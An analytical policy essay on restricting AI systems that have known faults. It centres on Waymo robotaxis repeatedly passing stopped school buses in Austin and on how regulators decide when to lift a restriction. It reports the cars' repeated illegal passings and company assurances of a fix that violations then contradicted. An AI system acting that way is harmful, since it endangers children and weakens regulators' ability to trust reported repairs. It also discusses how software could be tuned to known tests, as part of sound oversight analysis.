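On 20 November 2025, Austin's school district told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the school year began, about 1.5 times a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five of these violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district's lawyers wrote that it could not allow Waymo "to continue endangering our students" while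 the company attempted a fix.

They demanded that Waymo stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. A weekday-only pause would cover about a quarter of the hours in a week.

Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations", an Austin ISD spokesperson said in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The company believed its 17 November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In early December, the district provided seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

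By mid-January the count was 24, and the district asked again. Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and that their behaviour around buses had materially improved, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the company says it has had no citations since March 2026, though the federal review of the fix is still open.

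### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The company counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes using police records for the areas where it operates. It excludes freeways from the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

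Waymo also adjusts its estimate of the human crash rate upward, because roughly 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, got a similar result with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer that injured someone. In Austin, where the sample was small, the overall crash rates were about equal.

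About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, which lowers the number of injuries without making the driving any better. But The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that airbags can deploy in an empty car, and Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often is therefore good, but it has little bearing on how they behave around stopped school buses. Teoh and colleagues' data ended eight months before the software release that Waymo blamed for the fault. The data included only one pedestrian crash, too few to show whether Waymo's cars were safer for pedestrians. Waymo's own comparison combines all its software versions. The company says the comparison isn't meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough", which it decides through a separate process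 before each release.

A rare fault can also do serious harm without changing the average much. Based on Waymo's published rates, its cars had about 11 injury crashes over 21 million miles in Austin, while human drivers would have had about 68 over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had also hit ten children beside school buses there, the company could still have reported 69% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

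### When the risk falls on someone else

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that a driverless car should behave in every specific situation "at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver would". By that standard, fewer crashes at intersections can't make up for passing a stopped school bus. One reason to accept this standard is fairness, since the passengers who benefit from safer trips are not the children who have to cross in front of the cars.

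However, children who take the bus also walk, cycle and ride in cars on the same streets. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so a child in Austin may be safer overall with Waymo's cars in the city, even with the bus fault. This is less likely true of a road worker, who may spend whole shifts beside lanes that driverless cars sometimes enter by mistake.

A company that relies on its average safety record should show that the people most exposed to the known weakness are safer too. Waymo publishes separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but not for children or road crews.

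These people also have no part in the decision. Peña (2026) explained in *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee that Waymo's chief safety officer, chief product officer and one of its co-chief executives make the final decision on deployment. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks whether decisions to suspend service should involve people outside the company. The Austin case is a good argument for involving them, because the school district knew more than Waymo about when and where children would be in the road.

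### People pass school buses too

Human drivers illegally passed school buses about 39.3 million times in a year, according to a 2025 survey cited by School Bus Fleet. The Austin school district had issued more than 7,000 violations by January, including 24 to Waymo. But Waymo had only about 200 cars there. Koopman calculates that Waymo had 12 violations per 100 cars, compared with roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers, and estimates that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse.

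That estimate is per car, but a taxi may spend most of the day on the road while a private car is parked. If each Waymo car met six times as many stopped buses as the average private car, a twelvefold difference would shrink to twofold.

The better measure is violations per stopped bus encountered. Peña told senators that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week, according to *Senators grill Waymo and Tesla over robotaxi safety, liability, and China*. If 1,500 of those were in Austin, 1.5 violations a week would be one in 1,000. But that rate can't settle the argument without the same figure for human drivers. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it might be able to calculate both rates by counting the cars that stop and the cars that don't.

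Critics also point out that people learn from their tickets. About 98% of drivers who received one in Austin during the autumn semester did not receive a second, an assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin, while Waymo kept getting them. This is a little unfair, because it compares one person, who may rarely meet a bus, with an entire fleet. Still, unlike one driver's carelessness, a software fault is shared. A bad release can give every car the same weakness within days, and a good one can remove it just as quickly. The case for an interim restriction was strong in Austin because Waymo had twice told the district that the problem was fixed, but violations continued.

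Teoh and colleagues note that average crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating the average doesn't make a car "safe". A careful driver is a reasonable standard for judging whether Waymo's software is good enough. But for a decision about whether to pause the service, the right comparison is with the people who would drive instead, some of whom will be distracted.

### Known hazards and broken laws

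Koopman argues that Waymo should have kept its cars away from loading school buses once it knew the cars were mishandling them, though he doesn't demand perfection in every situation. The company could have avoided scheduled stops at pick-up times, treated every stopped bus as if it were loading, or put safety drivers in the cars. Austin's school district has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016.

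A child's injury is just as bad whether or not the company knew about the fault that caused it, but harm from a known fault is easier to prevent. A company can often avoid a known fault by changing a route, whereas the only sure way to avoid unknown faults is to drive less everywhere, which also gives up the safety benefit. Waymo's overall record is therefore a good argument against banning driverless cars over what might go wrong, but it doesn't justify sending a car down a street with a known problem when it could take the next one.

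Waymo's argument against waiting for perfect technology has the same limitation. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But Austin wanted a pause of about eight hours a day until the fault was fixed.

Koopman also argues that a human driver couldn't escape a ticket for passing a stopped school bus by citing an otherwise excellent record. That is a good reason to fine Waymo, or to create something like licence points for driverless fleets, as Koopman suggests, but it doesn't show that a pause would prevent injuries. A reader replied to Koopman that nearly everyone breaks traffic laws daily, and that we should choose the approach that saves the most lives. But the school bus law is more important than most, because children who trust the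 traffic to stop may step into the road without looking.

### What a pause would have changed

A pause makes sense if it prevents more harm than it causes, including harm from whatever people use instead. Suppose it removes *m* million miles of driverless travel, and people drive a share *s* of those miles themselves. If Waymo's cars have *W* injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have *H*, the pause adds *m* × (*sH* − *W*) injury crashes. To be worthwhile, it has to prevent more than that at school buses.

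Waymo's Austin figures are 0.52 for *W* and 3.25 for *H*. Suppose the pause lasted 16 school weeks and removed a million miles of driving, or about 60 miles per car each school day. At 1.5 illegal passings a week, the pause would have prevented 24.

| Share of lost miles driven by people | Injury crashes added | Share of passings that would have to injure someone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 | 1 in 9 |
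| 50% | 1.1 | 1 in 22 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 1 in 82 |

Illegal passings almost never do that much harm. NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023. With about 39 million illegal passings a year, that is roughly one death for every 11 million passings. Injuries are more common than deaths, but surely far rarer than one in every 82 passings. Waymo's passings may have been more dangerous than typical human ones, and many people would give extra weight to an injured child. Even so, the pause the district wanted would probably have led to more injuries than it prevented, unless people drove only a small share of the miles Waymo would have driven.

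People might not have replaced all the lost miles by driving. Some of Waymo's miles are empty trips between passengers, which nobody would need to replace if those passengers drove themselves, and some passengers might take a bus or stay at home. If people had driven less than 16% of the lost miles, the pause would have reduced injuries even without counting school buses. The table probably also overstates the human crash rate for the hours of the pause, which were in the morning and afternoon, because crashes are more frequent late at night.

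On the other hand, hailing a newer car with a human driver wouldn't make up much of the difference in safety. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims, which found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers in the newest cars.

A narrower restriction is much easier to justify. Suppose that routing Waymo's cars around scheduled school bus stops at pick-up and drop-off times would have prevented half of the passings and added 1% to the distance driven. The extra 10,000 miles would cause about 0.005 injury crashes, so the detours would prevent more injury crashes than they caused if more than one in about 2,300 of the prevented passings would have injured someone. It isn't clear that the passings were that dangerous. But the detours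 would have added so little distance and risk that the law, and children's trust that drivers will obey it, seem reason enough to make them.

Smith (2026), in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, takes a similar position on driverless cars in general. Smith would advise communities not to ban them, because conventional driving is the greater danger, but told senators that a company shouldn't keep responding to failures by saying it has fixed the problem.

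### A diagnostic tool and a software agent

The same comparison can lead to a different conclusion in medicine, because the patients at risk may get none of the benefit. Suppose clinicians miss 15% of cases among 10,000 people with a disease. A diagnostic tool misses 8% among 9,500 of these people, but 30% among a subgroup of 500.

| Who reads the scans | Missed in subgroup | Missed in everyone else | Total missed |
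|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians read all | 75 | 1,425 | 1,500 |
| Tool reads all | 150 | 760 | 910 |
| Clinicians read subgroup, tool reads the rest | 75 | 760 | 835 |

Withdrawing the tool would add 590 missed cases, so its average performance is a good argument against a complete ban. But if the hospital can identify the weak subgroup beforehand, it's better still to have staff handle those patients and use the tool for the rest. Staff could have identified the subgroup for the chest X-ray model that did worst on patients without a chest drain, since they know who has one. They couldn't do this for subtle fractures, because they would have to find the fracture first.

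If the hospital can't separate the subgroup, using the tool alone still leads to the fewest missed cases overall, but it doubles the number missed in the subgroup. A schoolchild in Austin benefits from safer driving for the rest of the day, but a patient in the subgroup gains nothing from the tool's accuracy on other people's scans and would have good reason to refuse its use. The hospital could have clinicians recheck some of the scans that the tool marks as clear, to learn which patients it works poorly for.

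The person who benefits from a software agent is often also the person it harms. Suppose an agent saves $20 worth of time on each job but destroys $5,000 worth of files once in 2,000 jobs, an expected loss of $2.50 a job. If people doing the work by hand lose files of the same value once in 5,000 jobs, their expected loss is $1 a job. Banning the agent would give up $20 a job to avoid $1.50 in expected losses. But if a backup costs five cents a job and would prevent four in five of the agent's losses, it would avoid $2 in expected losses a job, and the agent's good average doesn't justify omitting the backup.

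The average is also less reassuring to one person than to a large company. A freelancer who gives the agent 500 jobs a year would save $10,000 worth of time and have about a 22% chance of losing files at least once. That may be acceptable if the loss really is $5,000, but the time saved can't replace files that are the only copy of several years' research.

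## How can a rule name a situation, and what evidence should lift it?

A rule can name a situation if it also specifies who must recognise it. In California, emergency officials can now identify such situations for driverless cars, while companies that offer companion chatbots have to recognise suicidal users themselves. Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder, because the best evidence comes from encounters with the situation, and there will be few of these if it is rare.

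### Closing an area during an emergency

Since 1 July 2026, police officers, emergency dispatchers and other first responders in California have been able to close an area to driverless cars during an emergency. Under the statute, published by FindLaw, an official sends the company an "emergency geofencing message" giving the location and how long to avoid it. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay away. The official can extend the closure if the emergency lasts longer than expected.

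The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that cars already inside the area must leave, but gives no deadline. An earlier draft of the rules drew objections that it went further than the statute. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the department agreed and changed its definition of an avoidance area to match the statute.

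An instruction to leave also doesn't help a car that is stuck waiting for remote assistance, as many of Waymo's cars were at dark traffic lights during the San Francisco blackout. The state therefore requires companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, on a dedicated telephone line and through a voice device on the car. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, have it move as directed, or let the official move it. One caller in the blackout spent 53 minutes on hold, so a 30-second response would be a large improvement if companies have enough staff to comply during a similar emergency.

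A fire department also has to prepare, because a company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information after an official tells it that they want to start sending these messages. If a department first asks during a fire, it may not get to use the system until long after the fire is out.

Emergency geofencing avoids the main weakness of trigger detection, since a car doesn't have to recognise a fire scene to stay away from one. A person recognises the emergency and marks the area, and the software keeps the car out of it. But this works only if the situation lasts long enough and somebody reports it. A school bus may finish loading in less than two minutes, and an officer who steps into a junction to direct traffic is unlikely to send a message first.

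Other states may get similar rules. In July, Moon reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026) that NHTSA had identified a pattern of such interference and demanded a solution from the companies. Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that supporters say would set nationwide standards (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first*, 2026).

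### Requiring a protocol for suicidal users

Companion-chatbot laws leave detection to the company. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol, and a user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

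This duty applies in any conversation with a covered chatbot, whatever the topic, whereas Illinois's therapy law depends on what service a company offers. But California's law still uses a product category, companion chatbots, to decide which companies have the duty. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, as well as some voice assistants and video game characters.

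A general assistant that remembers earlier conversations could well meet this definition, because people use it for much more than technical help. Its maker might reply that it isn't designed to meet social needs, but the legal test is only whether it can meet them. Companies care a great deal about how these definitions are worded. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to get states to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

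By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws commonly include crisis protocols, but they differ in which products they cover and what they require. In Washington and Oregon, for example, companies must have a public protocol before they offer the chatbot and use "evidence-based or reasonable methods" to identify users at risk (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026).

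California's law also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but sets no minimum sensitivity. Suppose one company's detector catches 95% of users who express suicidal thoughts and another's catches 50%. Both companies could publish accurate descriptions of their protocols. A court might decide the second company's protocol is inadequate, but a regulator couldn't tell the two apart from the descriptions alone.

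A legislature could set a minimum score, such as 90%, on a test that an independent body runs, but choosing the test is difficult. A company could pass with a detector that recognises explicit statements but misses adolescents who disclose indirectly, so the test would have to include long conversations in which the signs build up gradually. It would also need a limit on false alarms, because a chatbot could otherwise pass by showing a crisis line after every message.

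### Requiring a car to notice that it is leaving its domain

Driving rules can name a set of conditions and require the car to respond when it meets one. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for a permit to list the conditions in which its cars cannot drive or cannot drive reliably. The department's examples include fog, wet roads and construction zones. The company must also describe how a car reacts when it meets a listed condition or finds itself outside its operational design domain, for instance by moving away from traffic and stopping.

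These rules could cover a stopped school bus if a company listed one as a restricted condition. But companies have a reason to keep the list short. They can drive in any condition they don't list without asking, and they need the department's approval to remove one from the permit. The department could reduce this incentive by supplying its own list of common situations, including school buses and police directing traffic, and requiring companies to respond to each one.

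UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-type roads while a driver remains available. It distinguishes between planned and unplanned events. A planned event, such as the car's motorway exit, is known in advance, so the system must prompt the driver to take over early enough that the car can still stop safely beforehand if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or an approaching emergency vehicle, the system must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the event.

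If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a manoeuvre to stop. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, it travels about 360 metres in that time. During the wait, the car must drive competently in the conditions it is trying to leave, or begin an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent.

Since 2022, European Union rules for fully driverless vehicles have similarly required the system to recognise the limits of its domain and reach a fallback state. The UN forum that wrote Regulation No. 157 has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving. All these duties work best for conditions that somebody has written down and that the car can sense. Waymo's cars sensed the school buses, but their own assessment did not indicate that they had left their domain.

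### A repair that may not have worked

Waymo's school bus recall shows how hard it can be to tell when a weakness has ended. The faulty software release was dated 20 August 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about one car in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and considered it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

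After engineers found the cause, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The last car received it on 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The company filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after finishing the repair.

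A rule that restricts cars only during a recall can take effect too late if the company fixes the software first. California can immediately suspend driverless cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving software. A similar rule in Texas would probably not have stopped any trips in Austin, because every affected car already had the new software by the time of the recall. An interim restriction would work better if it started when the company confirms the fault, or when the company's incident rate rises above a set level.

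NHTSA replaced this investigation with a recall query, opened in November 2026, to review the remedy. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers almost three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, but it has not made the total public.

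Waymo's reply that it has received no school bus citations since March is compatible with NHTSA's statement. The incidents after the repair could have happened between November and March, or the police may not have issued citations for them. They can't all be from the Austin count, which rose only from 19 on 20 November to 24 in mid-January. If NHTSA counted all of those 19, most of the incidents after the repair must have happened outside Austin or after mid-January.

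The Austin figures alone don't show much improvement in the first weeks after the district's letter of 20 November. Before the letter, the cars were committing about 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, the district would have expected seven or eight more in the roughly five school weeks between the letter and mid-January, and it recorded five. Even if nothing had changed, there was about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer.

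The record since March is much stronger evidence. It covers about 20 school weeks, and even at one citation a week, 20 weeks without any would be extremely unlikely. This assumes that the cars met as many buses as before and that somebody was still looking for violations. The cars may now handle buses well, but the November 2025 repair may be only part of the reason.

### A boundary for one version of the software

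The recall defined the defective product by its software version, from the 20 August release up to the 5 November release. A car that passed a school bus in December was running software the recall described as repaired. If the later incidents had a different cause, engineers could have fixed the original fault completely and still left children at risk.

A restriction based on tests of one version has the same problem. One based on Waymo's weaknesses in July 2025 would have left out school buses, and one written in October might have been too broad, or covered the wrong situations, after the November update.

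California's permit rules mostly cover changes to the boundary itself. A company must apply again before it adds a type of road or a new area, raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph, changes its operating hours, removes a restricted condition, or adds a new vehicle model. Software releases are not on this list unless they make one of those changes. A company could therefore replace its software for predicting what other drivers will do without any change to its permit.

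Requiring approval for every release would be a mistake. Waymo sent out its school bus correction within three weeks of deciding to make it, while the department allows itself 30 business days just to check whether a permit application is complete. A known fault would stay on the road while the company waited for permission. A more practical rule would allow the update but keep any existing restriction until evidence from the new version justified lifting it.

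### How many clean encounters are enough

If a repaired car meets the trigger *n* times and never fails, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). After 300 encounters without a failure, the limit is about 1%.

The rule approximates the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance. If the car fails in a share *p* of encounters, and encounters are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

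Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters with the trigger and no failures. How long that takes depends on how often the trigger comes up. The table assumes a fleet that gives half a million rides a week and meets the trigger once in 10,000 rides, or 50 times a week.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Rides needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
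| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 million | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 million | 60 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 million | 600 weeks |

A software company might release dozens of updates in 60 weeks. If every release restarted the count, the count might never reach 3,000, but if none did, most of the evidence would come from software the cars no longer used. One compromise is to restart the count only when a release changes how the car handles the trigger, but such changes can be hard to recognise. In Waymo's August release, engineers changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and this also changed how the cars behaved at school buses.

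A large fleet encounters school buses fairly often. Waymo has told senators that its cars safely handle thousands of these encounters every week, so it could have reached 3,000 within a few weeks of the November update. An interim restriction in Austin could have ended as soon as cars elsewhere had completed that many encounters without a violation. In fact the cars kept committing violations, so the regulator would have had reason to leave the restriction in place.

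A good system can also fail a test that requires a perfect record. Suppose a repaired car fails once in 10,000 encounters, ten times better than required. It still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 encounters. A regulator can allow for this by setting a longer test that permits one or two failures. Showing that the car meets the same 1-in-1,000 limit takes about 4,700 encounters with one failure allowed, and about 6,300 with two. The regulator has to set the test length and the number of failures allowed before testing starts, because a company that can extend a test until the figures look good will pass too easily.

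The calculation assumes that encounters are independent and that every failure is noticed. If the same car passes the same bus at the same stop every morning, 100 mornings without a failure are much weaker evidence than 100 encounters without a failure on different streets. If monitoring catches only half of all failures, 3,000 encounters with no recorded failures rule out only a rate above about 1 in 500.

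Test cars can meet a minimum distance requirement while encountering a rare trigger very few times. California requires most applicants who want to change the boundary of an existing permit to drive at least 25,000 test miles. If the trigger comes up once every 1,000 miles, the cars would encounter it about 25 times, and a clean record would rule out only a failure rate above about 12%. The mileage requirement may still be useful for finding common problems, and the company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the cars are safe.

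A regulator should consider engineering evidence as well as statistics. If a fault came from a single line of code and engineers can show that they removed it, that may justify lifting a restriction well before 3,000 encounters. California's rules allow this and don't require a set number of encounters. A company can ask the department to lift a restriction, including the freeway order of November 2026, by submitting data on how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

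That flexibility is sensible for a fault that engineers fully understand, but Waymo also had a convincing explanation in November 2025. It had found the cause, fixed it and validated the fix. A regulator who relied on that explanation would have lifted the restriction too soon, whereas requiring even a modest number of encounters without a violation would have shown that violations were continuing. An explanation should therefore reduce the number of encounters a regulator requires, but not eliminate the requirement.

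### Testing staged encounters

A company can stage the trigger instead of waiting for it to come up by chance. If each car can complete a staged encounter every five minutes, ten cars can complete 3,000 in 25 hours. The company can also gather this evidence while a restriction keeps the cars away from real triggers.

Suppose that in the four-hour test in Austin in December 2025, each of the two Waymo cars met a bus every two minutes, for a total of 240 encounters. A test with no failures would have ruled out a failure rate above about 1.25%. But if the real rate was 1 in 1,000, the cars had about a 79% chance of passing without a failure. The test also took place in a parking lot, which lacks most of what surrounds a bus on a real street. Waymo cars committed further violations after the test.

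Engineers need far fewer tests if they know which encounters are dangerous. Suppose the software mistakes the car for an obstruction in 1% of school bus encounters, fails in 10% of those, and never fails in the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. If engineers test ordinary encounters, they need about 3,000 without a failure to rule out a higher rate. If they test only the dangerous 1%, they need 30 without a failure to rule out a rate above 10% in that group, which also limits the overall rate to 1 in 1,000.

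This hundredfold saving holds only if the engineers know what makes an encounter dangerous, can estimate how often such encounters happen, and are right that the other 99% are safe. If the software has a second fault that appears when a bus stops on a hill, and every test takes place on level ground, the tests won't reveal it no matter how many are run.

Simulation makes it easier to vary the hill, the light and the other traffic, and it can repeat an encounter thousands of times overnight. It is especially good for checking an old failure, because engineers can replay the recording with the new software. But a recording can't show what the other drivers would have done if the Waymo car had stayed where it was, so the simulator has to model their behaviour. If it used the same predictions as the August release, it could reproduce that release's mistake and score it as correct.

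Thousands of simulated runs also don't count as thousands of independent encounters if they are small variations on ten recordings. They may be convincing evidence that the new software handles those ten, but they are weak evidence that it would handle an eleventh. A company can check how far to trust its simulator by testing whether it predicts failures that have already happened on the road. If the simulator misses many of them, the company has little reason to trust a clean result for the next version.

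A regulator could keep some test encounters secret so the company couldn't tune its software to them. Recordings of past violations from the Austin district's bus cameras would be a good source for them. Each secret test becomes less useful once the company has seen the result, so the regulator would need a steady supply of new ones.

Restrictions can also end in stages. California can require a person in the car who is ready to take over, or limit the size of a fleet. Suppose Waymo's cars each meet one stopped school bus a week. At that rate, 100 supervised cars driving at school hours would take 30 weeks to reach 3,000 encounters, but they would reach 300 in the first three weeks. If the cars handled all 300 correctly, the regulator could let a few hundred cars drive unsupervised and keep counting encounters. The public would face some risk at each stage, but much less than if the whole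 fleet were released at once.

### Utah's first 500 patients

Utah is reducing physician supervision of a medical AI system in stages. On 5 October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review). For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

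If the system handled 100 patients without a serious error, the rule of three would put its rate of serious errors below about 3%, and 500 such patients would lower the limit to 0.6%. Samples of this size are reasonable for finding common mistakes. If the system misread one patient in 20, physicians would almost certainly notice within the first 100.

The physicians' first reviews could easily miss a rare trigger. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rash that looks like acne but needs different treatment, and the system always gets these patients wrong. The chance that at least one of them is among the first 100 patients is about 10%, and among the first 500 it is about 39%. The pilot would most likely move to weekly sampling before any physician had seen the problem. Physicians would need to review about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one with this rash.

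Physicians may not find it quickly through the weekly sample either. If the system treats 1,000 patients a week and physicians check 50, they will review one of these cases about every 20 weeks on average. They also have to recognise the mistake from the photographs and answers the system collected. If the system never asked the question that would have revealed the other condition, the record may look normal.

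These risks are easier to accept because Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so most mistakes should do less harm than a wrong dose of a powerful drug. In effect, Utah has combined a narrow permission list with supervision that loosens as evidence accumulates. The same thresholds of 100 and 500 would be much too low for a system that prescribed blood thinners, because a rare mistake could kill someone.

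Utah could learn more from the same number of reviews by choosing which patients to check. Physicians could review every patient who returns because the treatment isn't working, along with patients whose photographs look least like typical acne. They would still need a random sample to find mistakes nobody had thought to look for. The state could also have dermatologists submit staged cases of conditions that resemble acne, which would test in an afternoon what might otherwise take thousands of patients to test.

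### Agreeing on changes in advance

US regulators can approve some changes to medical AI before a company makes them. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress authorised in 2022, a manufacturer describes its intended updates when it applies to sell a device. If the Food and Drug Administration accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

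The agency's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a chest X-ray tool might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to match the old one's sensitivity both on a fixed set of images and on the subset from patients without chest drains. The manufacturer could not use the plan to release a version that did better overall but worse on that subset.

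Deciding the test beforehand prevents a company from choosing whichever measure makes its new version look best, and avoids the delay of a fresh review for each update. Regulators of self-driving cars could borrow the idea by requiring every software release to pass the same tests involving school buses, closed lanes and police directions, whatever the release was meant to change. If Waymo had run a good enough school bus test on its August release, it might have found the fault before cars used the software on the street.

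A plan covers only the changes and harms that somebody thought of. A fixed set of images can't test for a disease that isn't in it, and a school bus test might not have included the combination that Waymo's software mishandled. The plan should also specify what happens if failures appear after release. A manufacturer could agree in advance to restore the previous version, or to send a whole group of patients back to clinicians, if errors exceeded a set rate. Both sides would then have already accepted the decision and could avoid a long argument about whether to restrict the system.

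### Who holds the evidence

To judge a repair, a regulator needs to know how often the system failed and how often it encountered the situation that triggers the failure. For driverless cars, the company usually has the best record of both. Waymo owns all the cars in the school bus recall, knows which software each was running, and can search their recordings for buses.

California collects data from these companies, including miles driven, collisions, hard braking and cars that become stuck, but none of it would necessarily reveal a car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus. The department also used to require companies that test cars to report every time the software disengaged, but it dropped this requirement, saying the reports provided no meaningful safety insights. The replacement requirement covers cases where a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably and a person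 takes over. It would miss a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus with all of its sensors working, because there is nobody to take over.

The department can also learn about failures through the police. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The department can then ask for every incident of the same type, with video and the software version. It should also ask how many times the cars handled the same situation correctly, since ten failures in 100 encounters call for a very different response from ten in 100,000.

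It helps if someone other than the company also counts violations. In its recall, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but the Austin district counted more violations than that. The recall covered one specific cause and the district counted every violation, so the difference doesn't mean that Waymo hid anything. But a regulator with only Waymo's figure would have seen a much smaller problem to investigate.

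The California DMV requires companies to describe how their evidence supports their safety case but not to submit all of it, because the material may be highly technical and very large. That is reasonable for a first application. But when a company asks the department to lift a restriction, the relevant evidence is much narrower, and the department could ask for the recording of every encounter with the trigger since the repair.

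Chatbot regulators will have even less evidence. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. Washington and Oregon also require yearly counts of referrals. A company that reports 10,000 referrals may have caught almost everyone who needed help, or it may have missed another 40,000 people. If the number doubles the next year, the detector may have improved, or the company may have gained users or raised more false alarms.

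Reviewers who sampled unflagged conversations to estimate how many cases the detector misses might find very few. If one conversation in 1,000 includes a suicidal disclosure and the detector misses 20% of these, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 unflagged conversations to find one. They could save time by starting with conversations that almost triggered an alert, but those might not include users whose language the detector doesn't recognize at all.

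This also raises a serious privacy problem, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. California's law keeps personal information out of the yearly reports. A company could let independent clinicians read a random sample of conversations with names removed, ideally from users who had agreed to it, and publish only the estimated sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Users who agree may differ from those who don't, so the estimate would be imperfect, but a regulator would still learn much more from it about whether the protocol works than from a count of how often a banner appeared.

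## How do the three restrictions compare on the same gap?

A detector that hands cases over to someone else prevents more failures than a well-targeted ban only if the handoff almost never goes wrong. Using both can leave fewer failures than either alone. But false alarms, harm from whatever people use instead, and triggers nobody has identified can each change the ranking.

### A million uses with 100 triggers

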